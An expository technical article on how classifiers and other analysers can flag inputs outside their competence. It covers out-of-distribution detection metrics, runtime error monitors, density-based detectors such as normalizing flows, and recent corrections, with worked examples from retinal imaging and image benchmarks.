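# How an automated analyser can signal that an input lies outside its competence

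## What the signal must report, and how it is measured

An automated analyser is any system that takes an input and returns a judgement about it. Examples include an image classifier that names the object in a photograph, a language model that answers a question, and a tool that interprets the internals of another model. Most analysers return an answer for almost any input, including inputs they have no basis to judge. An analyser's competence is the set of inputs on which its answers are reliable. An in-distribution signal is a number or flag, given with the answer, that indicates whether the input lies within that set.

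Research on these signals goes by several names, including out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, misclassification detection, selective classification and uncertainty quantification. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that researchers in all these fields state the same aim, which is to catch a classifier's mistakes when it is in use. However, they test their methods by different protocols and rarely compare them with methods from the other fields. Part of the problem is that they disagree about what the signal should indicate.

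### A scan reader and an unfamiliar machine

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to image the retina in cross-section. *GABNet* describes a neural network that sorts OCT scans into "normal" and three kinds of abnormality. Its training scans came from one make of scanner, the Spectralis. The network performed worse on 256 scans that a Beijing hospital made on a different scanner, the Cirrus HD, which produces less sharp images. The researchers suggest that the lower sharpness may be the reason.

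A label alone does not show whether the input lies outside the classifier's competence. A classifier of this kind typically computes a raw number for each category, the logit z_k, and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). These probabilities are positive and sum to one whatever the input. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a postcode reader that meets a squashed insect on the page. The reader must still divide its probability among the ten digits because it has no "none of the above" option. The loss of accuracy outside a classifier's competence can be large. In *Strategies to Improve Convolutional Neural Network Generalizability and Reference Standards*, the accuracy of one glaucoma reader fell from 94.4% to 72.4% when the researchers moved it to a second dataset. They could see the decline because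 they had the correct diagnoses to compare with, which a clinic that relies on the reader does not have.

### A score and a threshold

The signal is usually a score s(x), one number for each input x, and a threshold τ. The system flags x if s(x) exceeds τ and otherwise returns its answer. A simple choice is s(x) = 1 − max_k p_k(x), one minus the largest softmax probability, which is high when no class has a high probability. Other scores measure how far the features of x, the numbers by which a network represents it internally, lie from those of the training inputs. Many papers reverse the sign, so that a high score means "safe".

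In an interview with Creighton (2018), *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich describes the flag as an alarm that should trigger a safety action chosen in advance. A self-driving car, for example, might slow down and pull over. The right threshold τ depends on how harmful a missed input is compared with a needless alarm.

A high score could mean that x came from somewhere other than the training distribution, that x looks unlike the training data, or that the answer on x will be wrong. Papers readily switch between these meanings, which is harmless for many inputs but causes problems for some.

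### Where origin, resemblance and error part company

Whether x comes from the training distribution depends on the process that produced it. Suppose a patient with a very unusual eye is scanned at the clinic that supplied the training scans, on the same machine. The scan comes from the training distribution but looks like almost nothing in the training set. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, separate outlier detection from OOD detection because an outlier may lie in a sparse region of the training distribution without any distribution shift.

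The reverse happens too. The same researchers trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily, even though they look different to a person. A distance measured in those features detected the dogs barely better than chance. How similar two inputs are therefore depends on the representation used to compare them.

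An input's origin also does not determine whether the analyser will get it wrong. In *Validation of Deep Learning–Based Automatic Retinal Layer Segmentation Algorithms*, networks that trace the layers of the retina were trained on 25,728 cross-sections and performed well on scans from a device not used in training. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) report that their image classifier got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, even though training images are as in-distribution as an input can be.

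Whether an image looks ordinary does not determine whether the network labels it correctly. Guérin and colleagues show a photograph of a cat, brightened until it is badly washed out, that the network still labels "cat". In an adversarial attack, someone alters an ordinary-looking image too slightly for a person to notice, and the network gets it wrong.

| Input | From outside the training distribution? | Looks unlike the training data? | Answer wrong? |
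|---|---|---|---|
| Very unusual eye, familiar clinic and scanner, read correctly | No | Yes | No |
| Scan from a new device, layers traced correctly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary scan from the familiar clinic, misread | No | No | Yes |
| Dog, shown to the aeroplane, cat and truck classifier | Yes | Not in the network's features | Yes |

A clinician presumably cares most about the last column. Origin and resemblance are still useful because designers can work on them without a collection of labelled failures, and because accuracy tends to fall as inputs move away from the training data.

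### Kinds of shift, kinds of uncertainty

How far the columns diverge depends on what has changed. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answer is still among those the analyser can give. Standard examples are added noise, typed characters in place of handwriting, and cartoons in place of photographs. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a category the analyser never learned, so none of its possible answers is right, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives an aeroplane.

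The same scan reader can face both covariate shift and semantic shift. *Automated deep learning-based AMD detection and staging in real-world OCT datasets* describes a reader trained on Topcon scans of patients with age-related macular degeneration. The paper warns that the reader may not generalise to Cirrus or Spectralis scans, which would be a covariate shift. It also mentions OOD detection as a possible way to handle scans of patients with other eye diseases, which would be a semantic shift.

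Researchers grade semantic shift as near or far. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears. A meerkat is near out-of-distribution (OOD) because it is an unknown animal in a familiar kind of picture, while a house number is far OOD. An ape of a breed missing from the training set is covariate shift, because "ape" is still the correct label. Jaeger and colleagues find the word "near" misleading, since the unfamiliar ape is nearer to the training data than the meerkat and OOD benchmarks leave such cases out.

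In practice, each grade is a list of datasets. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses the lists from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 categories, the near-OOD datasets are CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which contain similar photographs, and the far-OOD datasets contain handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes of places.

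Another distinction is between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself, so more training data would not remove it. For example, a scan blurred by eye movement may fit two diagnoses equally well. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data would reduce it. For example, an analyser trained on three cases of a rare disease could have learned any of several rules for recognising it.

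A score that rises with both kinds will flag the blurred scan from the familiar machine. Flagging it is useful if the aim is to catch errors, but a fault if the aim is to detect foreign origin. *Deep Learning‐Based Detection of Reticular Pseudodrusen in Age‐Related Macular Degeneration* describes a reader built and tested only on gradable scans. Its developers call for a separate model to find ungradable scans, which might otherwise produce misleading outputs.

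An analyser is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In Rudner and Toner's example, a calibrated analyser gives some retinal images an 80% probability of disease, and eight in ten of those show disease. A calibrated analyser can still provide no usable signal. If it is right on 70% of scans and states 70% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Rudner and Toner also stress that calibration on familiar scans guarantees nothing about unfamiliar ones.

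### Measures of a score

The OOD literature relies mainly on two measures, and both require a set of in-distribution inputs and a set of OOD inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input. It can be computed by comparing every such pair, without choosing a threshold. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance; the AUROC for the dogs above was 0.537.

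FPR@95 (false positive rate at 95%) is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that pass when the threshold τ is set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. A lower value is better.

FPR@95 can refer to two different measures. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat in-distribution inputs as the "positive" class while others treat OOD inputs that way. If OOD inputs are the positives, FPR@95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the system flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. For one detector they simulated, with an AUROC of 84.7%, FPR@95 is 46% under this definition and 80% under the one given above.

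Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that evaluations often tune the threshold separately for each OOD dataset, whereas a deployed system needs one threshold, set before anyone knows what inputs will arrive. AUROC also doesn't measure the width of the gap between the two groups' scores. Two of their simulated detectors reach an AUROC of 100%, but one has a wide gap in which almost any threshold works, while the other has a gap so narrow that a slightly misplaced threshold ruins the separation.

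Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 measures whether the analyser's answers are right. That requires coverage, the share of inputs answered, and selective risk, the error rate on those answered. If an analyser receives 1,000 scans, answers 800 and gets 40 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. A stricter threshold τ lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, also lowers risk. Plotting risk against coverage as τ varies gives the risk–coverage curve, and the area under it (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage.

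Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main measure because it reflects both the accuracy of the classifier and the quality of the score. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, who want to isolate the score, subtract the lowest area attainable at the classifier's accuracy. When OOD inputs are present, Li, Sha and colleagues count each one that gets through as an error:

selective risk = (accepted in-distribution inputs with wrong answers + accepted OOD inputs) / all accepted inputs

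When coverage is calculated over in-distribution inputs alone, rejecting an out-of-distribution input carries no penalty. This suits semantic shift, where every answer to such an input is wrong, but under covariate shift it would penalise the analyser for correct answers.

### When foreign inputs are rare

AUROC and FPR@95 do not change with the proportion of OOD inputs, but the usefulness of a flag depends heavily on it. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the threshold accepts 95% of the other 9,900, the system wrongly flags 495 inputs. If FPR@95 is 60%, the system also accepts 60 of the 100 OOD inputs and flags 40. Of its 535 flags, 40 (7.5%) are correct.

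Someone who checks every flag will find a familiar input about 37 times out of 40. Of the 9,465 inputs whose answers get through, 60 are OOD, or 0.63%, which is only a little lower than the 1% with no signal.

More generally, let π be the share of OOD inputs, t the fraction of them that the system flags, and a the fraction of in-distribution inputs that it flags. The share of flags that are right is then

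πt / (πt + (1 − π)a).

With t = 0.4 and a = 0.05 as above, the share of flags that are correct rises from 7.5% when π is 1% to 47% when π is 10% and 89% when π is 50%. A detector that looks excellent on a balanced benchmark can therefore, with the same AUROC, have so many wrong flags in a clinic that its users lose patience.

Precision is this share of correct flags, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the system flags. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on uncertainty in neural networks, notes that the area under the precision-recall curve is the more informative summary where OOD inputs are rare. That area still depends on the share of OOD inputs in the benchmark, though, and few operators know the share in their own data. The method Dietterich's team devised for setting an alarm threshold requires an estimate of the share of unknown objects.

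### Judging monitors by the wrong answers they discard

Suppose a detector made no mistakes whatever about origin. Guérin and colleagues asked how many wrong answers would still get through. They use the word monitor for a component that rejects an analyser's answers while the system is running, and they define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

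where Ω(x) is the true answer. A perfect monitor rejects exactly the inputs outside D_f, which they call out-of-model-scope. The scope belongs to one particular model and shifts if someone retrains it, whereas the in-distribution domain depends only on the task and the training data.

They argue, in part, that nobody can say where "in-distribution" ends. When they brightened the CIFAR-10 test images by factors of two, three and four, their classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the images became out-of-distribution. By contrast, one can check whether an answer is right by comparing it with the labels.

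The experiments used three image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN), each paired with nine out-of-distribution (OOD) sets: three of novel categories, three of covariate shift (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three of adversarial attacks. With two network architectures, this gave 54 scenarios. A simulated perfect OOD detector rejected every OOD image and accepted all others. With novel categories, where the detector should do best, its median recall of the networks' errors was below 93%. Recall was lower still with covariate shift and adversarial attacks, where the detector also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

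They then compared six real monitors in pairs, once on detecting OOD images and once on detecting errors, and the two rankings differed. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which flags any input whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features, clearly had the highest recall of errors but no clear lead in detecting OOD images. Fitting the boxes only to training images that the network classified correctly raised the monitor's average recall from 0.75 to 0.77 and left its average precision at 0.68, a small gain that was consistent across scenarios.

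The 7% of missed errors depends on the mix of inputs, which the experiment fixed by pooling a test set with an OOD set. The classifier erred on 6.3% of familiar images from CIFAR-10 and is always wrong on OOD images, so when the two sets are equally large, few of its errors are on familiar images. In the population of 10,000 inputs with 100 OOD, the same classifier would make about 624 errors on familiar inputs and 100 on OOD ones. A perfect OOD detector would then miss 86% of the errors. The 7% figure therefore probably understates the paper's point wherever OOD inputs are rare.

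Later researchers have largely accepted the criterion without giving up OOD detection. Jaeger and colleagues argued much the same in the same year. When they compared methods from all the separate fields on every kind of failure, a plain softmax score performed best overall. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the criterion that a good monitor rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, whatever their origin. Shin and Kim report that feature-based scores designed for OOD detection predict errors consistently less well than the largest softmax probability does.

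However, "out-of-model-scope" no longer always means that the model's answer is wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term for inputs that fail to activate the internal features on which the model relies. This definition is a hypothesis about why an answer might be wrong.

Three of the four researchers behind the 2022 paper have since softened its position. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which they wrote with Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), treats checks on origin and checks on error as complementary. It tests the idea on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the conditions engineers designed the system for. Another compares four properties of the image, such as brightness,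 with the training images. The third examines the network's final-layer values for signs of error.

The network erred on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Together, the monitors caught about half of those errors, but they also rejected correct results on 31.1% of all images. When each monitor was considered alone, the error monitor caught about as many errors as the image-property monitor (4.0% of images against 4.1%) and rejected less than half as many correct results (6.6% against 15.0%).

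On deliberately corrupted images, the monitors' ranking reversed. Under the mildest random noise, the network erred on 31.9% of images. The image-property monitor caught all of these errors, while the error monitor caught errors on only 3.9% of images. But the image-property monitor did so by rejecting 99.8% of all images, most of which the network had read correctly. Dario and colleagues accept these false alarms, arguing that such corruption is rare in practice.

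Li, Sha and colleagues conclude instead that a single score cannot show both whether an input is in-distribution and whether to trust the answer, so they use two scores, each with its own threshold. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, adding a feature-distance score to the largest softmax probability cut the area under the risk–coverage curve by about a fifth for far OOD inputs (from 0.098 to 0.077) and by about 6% for near ones (from 0.241 to 0.226). Their measure uses the best pair of thresholds, chosen in hindsight, at every level of coverage, so two scores can never come out worse than one.

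In a stricter test, the thresholds were set on one out-of-distribution dataset, CIFAR-10, and applied to another, the handwritten digits of MNIST. The two scores together reached an F1 (which combines precision and recall, here for accepting correct answers) of 26.0, compared with 24.4 and 24.9 for the scores used alone. Thresholds set on MNIST itself would have given 31.9.

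## Density estimates: flagging inputs the training data make improbable

One way to judge an input's origin is to model the training inputs, without using the analyser's answers. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a probability density p(x) to those inputs and rejecting any x at which p(x) is low, because a network has seen few training examples in such a region and so has little basis for an answer there. The corresponding score is s(x) = −log p(x), and inputs with high scores are rejected. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) describes the usual threshold, in which the system accepts x if p(x) > λ. Its designers choose λ so that the accepted region contains a fixed share of the training distribution, such as 95%.

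A density is probability per unit of volume, not a probability. Suppose adult heights follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 170 cm and standard deviation 10 cm. The density at 170 cm is about 0.04 per centimetre, so roughly 4% of adults fall within the centimetre centred on that height. If height is measured in metres, the density at the same point is about 4 per metre. Bishop's rule still works after a change of unit because every density is multiplied by the same number, which preserves their order, but other changes of scale can alter it.

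### How a normalizing flow computes p(x)

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and fitting a density in so many dimensions was very hard before deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn the distribution of their training data. One kind, the normalizing flow, computes an invertible function f that turns an input x into a list z of the same length. Its designers choose a simple density p_z for z, usually a standard Gaussian, in which the components are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the original input:

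p(x) = p_z(f(x)) · |det ∂f/∂x|

The first factor is the density of the transformed point under the Gaussian. The second, the absolute determinant of the matrix of f's partial derivatives, measures how much f stretches the space around x. If f spreads a small neighbourhood of x over a large region, that neighbourhood receives more of the Gaussian's probability, and the density at x is higher. For the heights, f(x) = (x − 170)/10. The stretching factor is 1/10, because f maps ten centimetres to one unit. At 170 cm the Gaussian factor is 0.399, and multiplying the two gives the 0.04 above.

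Glow, a widely used flow for images, consists largely of coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into two halves and copies one half forward unchanged. Neural networks use that half to compute a scale factor and a shift for every number in the other half. Because the output still contains the copied half, the same networks can recompute the scale factors and shifts, so the layer can be inverted. The logarithm of its determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scale factors. Glow stacks many of these layers and mixes the numbers between them, so that no number is always in the copied half. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the average log p(x) of the training images.

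Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of dimensions. A lower value means a higher density.

### House numbers with a higher density than the training photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the flow model Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed densities for SVHN images of house numbers, which were not in its training data. They repeated the test with a flow trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST).

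| Flow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training set | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test set | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test set | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test set | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test set | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test set | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test set | 1.262 |

Bishop's rule would accept the house numbers more readily than the photographs. The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits over 3,072 dimensions, so the density at a typical house number is around 2^3300 times the density at a typical CIFAR-10 test image. The whole distribution of scores is shifted, so a few extreme images do not explain the difference in averages.

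Nalisnick and colleagues also observed the effect in RealNVP, a flow that predates Glow, and in two other kinds of generative model: the PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and the variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a few hidden variables and reconstructs it. A flow trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) gave house numbers a higher density than faces. A flow trained on ImageNet gave house numbers a higher density than ImageNet images, and did the same by a smaller margin for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Density works as Bishop intended in the reverse case, where a flow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than house numbers.

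Tests ruled out several plausible explanations for the gap. It was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have removed it. Averaging the likelihoods (the usual name for p(x) when x is fixed) of five separately trained flows left it almost unchanged. The formula's Gaussian factor was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the stretching factor was much higher. This suggested that the stretching factor was responsible, but a version of Glow rebuilt to stretch space equally everywhere still gave house numbers higher likelihoods.

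### Simple images are cheap to encode

For the rebuilt flow, Nalisnick and colleagues could say more. They approximated log p(x) to second order around the average image, which is much the same for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The expected log-density of house numbers then exceeds that of CIFAR-10 photographs by about

(1/2σ²) · (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²),

where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian and the α's depend on the flow's weights. The three numbers are the amounts by which the pixel variance of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN in the three colour channels. Because the α's enter as squares, the expression cannot be negative, whatever the flow has learned. In the researchers' phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller spread. The approximation is crude and covers only flows that stretch space equally, but it makes a prediction that they could check. Greying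 an image, which pulls its pixel values toward the middle, should raise its density, and it did. In Glow itself, an image of one constant colour scored 0.589 bits per dimension, far better than any real photograph.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give an explanation that applies to any kind of density model. If inputs come from a distribution Q and the model's distribution is P_θ, then

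−E_Q[log p(x)] = KL(Q‖P_θ) + H(Q).

The left side is the average number of bits needed to encode inputs from Q using the model. H(Q), the entropy of Q, is the average under an ideal code for Q, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P_θ) is the average number of extra bits needed because the code is based on P_θ instead. Foreign inputs need these extra bits, but if they are simple enough, their total can still be lower than that of the training data. In that case, if the gap between the two averages is large compared with the spread of the scores, the foreign image also needs fewer bits in most pairs of one foreign and one training image.

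The table above allows a rough split between the bits that images need under a flow trained on their own dataset and the extra bits they need under a mismatched flow. House numbers need 2.057 bits per dimension under a flow trained on house numbers and 2.389 under the CIFAR-10 flow, so the mismatch adds about 0.33, or about 1,000 bits per image. CIFAR-10 test images need 3.464 bits per dimension under their own flow, about 1.4 more than house numbers need under theirs. The mismatch therefore does raise the CIFAR-10 flow's total for house numbers, but the difference between the datasets is more than four times as large and masks the effect.

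The obvious repair is to subtract the inherent cost. The complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues estimates it with an ordinary image compressor. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, implement it as

s(x) = b(x) − c(x),

where b(x) is the image's bits per dimension under the flow and c(x) is the size of its PNG file in the same unit. A plain image has a low b(x) but also a low c(x), so its simplicity no longer counts in its favour. The correction needs a compressor that suits the data, and outside images there may be none. No single compressor is best for all foreign inputs either, so the choice of PNG is itself a guess about what they will look like.

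### Low-level features are shared

A related explanation is that much of what the models learn is common to different kinds of image. Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, trained one VAE on clothing and another on handwritten digits, each with several layers of hidden variables, and gave both the same images. The two models' early-layer features correlated strongly, and the correlation fell in later layers. The clothing model also reconstructed digits surprisingly well. Edges and strokes are much the same in both collections, and the early layers have so many dimensions that they dominate the likelihood, so the features that distinguish a shoe from a 7 contribute little to it.

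The remedy here is a likelihood ratio. A second model r(x) captures the generic features, and the system flags x when

log p(x) − log r(x)

is low. The ways of obtaining r differ. As Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem recount, Ren and colleagues trained it on randomly perturbed copies of the training data, while Schirrmeister and colleagues used millions of unrelated small images. The complexity correction belongs to the same family, with PNG in the role of r. Taking the average of the ratio over inputs from Q removes the entropy:

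E_Q[log p(x) − log r(x)] = KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖P_θ).

The score thus depends on whether the inputs are closer to the training distribution or to the reference distribution R. It can still fail if the foreign inputs are much further from R than the training data are, because the first term then becomes large. Havtorn and colleagues object that Ren's perturbations require some knowledge of how foreign inputs will differ from the training data, and that the method was tuned on a known foreign dataset.

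Their own ratio needs only one model. A VAE yields a lower bound L(x) on log p(x) instead of the exact value. They compute a second bound, L^{>k}(x), for which the model takes only the upper hidden layers from the image and fills in the lowest k layers with what it would expect given the upper ones. The score is

LLR^{>k}(x) = L(x) − L^{>k}(x).

For a familiar image, the upper layers contain enough information to rebuild it, so the difference is small. The clothing model reconstructs a digit well from its lowest layer, but from the higher layers the digit comes out looking like clothing, so the difference is large. The term log p(x) cancels exactly in this difference. The method assumes that the upper layers hold the meaning of an image, and someone must choose k. It may also flag rare but genuine inputs. When the researchers reconstructed a face with sunglasses from higher and higher layers,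 the sunglasses turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared.

### High density is not high mass

In high dimensions, the region of highest density may contain almost none of the probability. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, where the density is about e^1536 times that at a typical draw. But virtually every draw lies about 55 (the square root of 3,072) from the centre, because there is so much more volume at that distance. Bishop's rule would therefore rank an input at the centre as the most normal possible, even though such an input would be highly abnormal.

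Typicality tests therefore reject densities that are too high as well as those that are too low. For a single input, the score is

s(x) = |−log p(x) − Ĥ|,

where Ĥ is the average of −log p(x) over the training data, an estimate of the entropy. For a batch of inputs, the test uses their average log-density in place of the single value. Batches make the test more sensitive, but it can then judge only groups of inputs that share an origin.

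The test can miss foreign inputs that happen to have ordinary densities. Ĥ accounts for the entropy of the training data but not that of the incoming data, so, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note, low entropy in the incoming data can offset a large divergence from the model. The test can also make genuine training data look foreign when their densities vary widely. Bomatter and colleagues found that the images it ranked as most foreign were plain-background photographs from CIFAR-10 itself.

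They also tested these methods with modern flows, which turn noise into images by following a differential equation. They reported the results as AUROCs, where a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank foreign images as more familiar than images like the training data.

| Flow trained on | Foreign images | Likelihood alone | Typicality | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 |
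| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 |

Both methods largely solve the problem on the pair of datasets that made it famous, but neither is reliable on other pairs. The complexity correction did worse than the uncorrected likelihood when the flow was trained on faces, and typicality did worse than chance at detecting faces when the flow was trained on CIFAR-10. Results on such pairs can also depend on details unrelated to content. The researchers cite another detector whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when the smaller images were enlarged to match the larger ones and 0.502 when the larger ones were shrunk, because enlarging leaves a detectable blur.

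### Would a perfect density help?

These explanations leave open whether the problem lies in the models or in Bishop's rule. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the models. If photographs and house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of the photographs would give house numbers a density of zero, and the flows do not. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may contribute. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the two collections are disjoint, because even the slightest Gaussian noise in the pixels makes the density positive everywhere. That reply seems incomplete, because a little noise would still leave the density at a house number minute, whereas the flows give it a very high one.

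Le Lan and Dinh's main argument does not depend on this dispute, because it grants a perfect density. They begin from a principle: with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether something is an outlier should not depend on the coordinates used to describe it. An invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information, and a perfect classifier would give the same labels before and after. Densities, however, do change. If z = f(x), then

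p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|,

so the density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together.

In one dimension, a change of coordinates can remove every difference in density. For height, the new coordinate is the percentile, the share of people who are shorter. This is the cumulative distribution function, F(x), whose derivative is the density itself, so the change-of-variables formula gives p_X(x)/p_X(x) = 1. Someone 170 cm tall is now at 0.5 and someone 210 cm tall is at 0.99997, but the density at both is exactly 1, so no density threshold can separate them. Typicality fails as well, because every log-density is 0 and so is the entropy. The change loses no information, since the percentiles can be converted back into centimetres.

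The construction also works in many dimensions. One replaces the first coordinate with its percentile, the second with its percentile among inputs that share the same first coordinate, and so on, which spreads the data evenly over a cube. Le Lan and Dinh prove two stronger results. First, for any continuous scoring function s(x) that stays above some positive minimum, there are coordinates in which the density at each point equals s(x), so a suitable choice of coordinates can produce any ranking. Second, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap an inlier and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. Knowing that the data form a standard Gaussian therefore does not determine which inputs lie at its centre.

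Nobody describes images by percentiles in practice, and the paper concedes that people rarely choose coordinates to defeat a detector. It argues, however, that the usual coordinates are arbitrary too, since they depend on the camera's sensor, its processing and any later resizing. Its example is an image in which nearly all pixels are black, about one in a thousand is white and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies. But the black pixels are spread over a range of shades with a thousand times the volume of the white range, so both have a density of about 0.001. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001, so the density rule and the typicality test flag only the grey, which a viewer can barely tell from black.

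The argument shows that a density alone cannot define an outlier, though pixel coordinates may still be a good choice for a given task. Someone may have good reason to think that distances in certain coordinates reflect what matters, but that reason comes from knowledge of the task, not from the density. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a detector's designers must state such prior knowledge openly. One way to do so is to use a ratio p(x)/r(x), which stays the same when the coordinates change because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor. The designer then has to specify r, which amounts to guessing how anomalies are distributed. Bishop's rule also relies on such a guess, since it is the ratio with a uniform r, and which distribution counts as uniform depends on the coordinates.

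### A worse model that detects better

Li and colleagues make the same point with Bayes' rule. If π is the share of foreign inputs, then the odds that x is foreign are

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = (π / (1 − π)) · p(x | OOD) / p(x),

where p(x) is the density of the in-distribution inputs. Bishop's rule uses the denominator and leaves out the numerator.

Their example has a single dimension. In-distribution inputs X follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and outsiders Y follow N(2, 1). The detector uses a model N(μ, 1) and flags inputs at which the model's density is low, that is, inputs far from μ. The best-fitting model has μ = 0, the true mean. Its AUROC is the probability that an outsider lies further from 0 than an in-distribution input does:

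P(|Y| > |X|) = P((Y − X)(Y + X) > 0).

Both Y − X and Y + X are Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 2. They are also independent, because their covariance is Var(Y) − Var(X) = 0. Each is positive with probability q = Φ(2/√2) = 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The product is positive if both are positive or both negative, so

AUROC = q² + (1 − q)² = 0.855.

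As the model's mean μ moves toward minus infinity, the fit gets worse without limit, since the divergence from the true distribution is μ²/2. But every input then lies to the right of μ, so the inputs furthest from it are the largest, and the AUROC approaches P(Y > X) = P(Y − X > 0) = q = 0.921. It already equals 0.921 to three decimals at μ = −2.

No score can separate these two distributions better than x itself, because the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x) is exp(2x − 2), which increases with x. The true density p(x) is 0.054 at both −2 and 2, so Bishop's rule treats these inputs alike. However, OOD inputs are 7.4 times as dense as in-distribution inputs at 2 and only 0.0025 times as dense at −2.

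The misplaced model outperforms the true density only because the outsiders are on the right. If they followed N(−2, 1) instead, its AUROC would be 0.079, while that of the true density would still be 0.855. The true density is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who has no idea where outsiders will appear, but the example shows that a better estimate of p(x) does not necessarily make a better detector.

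Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real data. They fitted one Gaussian per class to an image classifier's ImageNet features, as the Mahalanobis distance score does. When they deliberately worsened the fit by moving the estimated covariances toward the identity matrix, detection improved steadily. Among RealNVP flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, those that fitted faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A diffusion transformer, an image generator that learns to remove noise, failed badly when they used its training loss as the score.

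### Repairs published in 2026

Bomatter and colleagues keep the flow but discard the likelihood. If the flow is perfect, in-distribution images map back to standard Gaussian noise. Such noise has independent components with identical distributions, so the 3,072 components of a single image's z should look like 3,072 separate draws from N(0, 1). That makes it possible to run a goodness-of-fit test on one image. Their method, called Signal in the Noise (SITN), computes two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic sorts the components, z₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ z₍D₎, and compares them with the Gaussian's cumulative distribution function:

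S_AD = −D − Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/D) · [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))].

The other statistic measures patterns across components. It is the standard deviation of the power spectrum of z divided by the spectrum's mean. This ratio is 1 for pure noise and higher if some frequencies dominate. SITN converts each statistic to its percentile among held-out in-distribution images and takes the larger of the two. Those images also determine the threshold, so the user can choose the false-alarm rate without any out-of-distribution examples.

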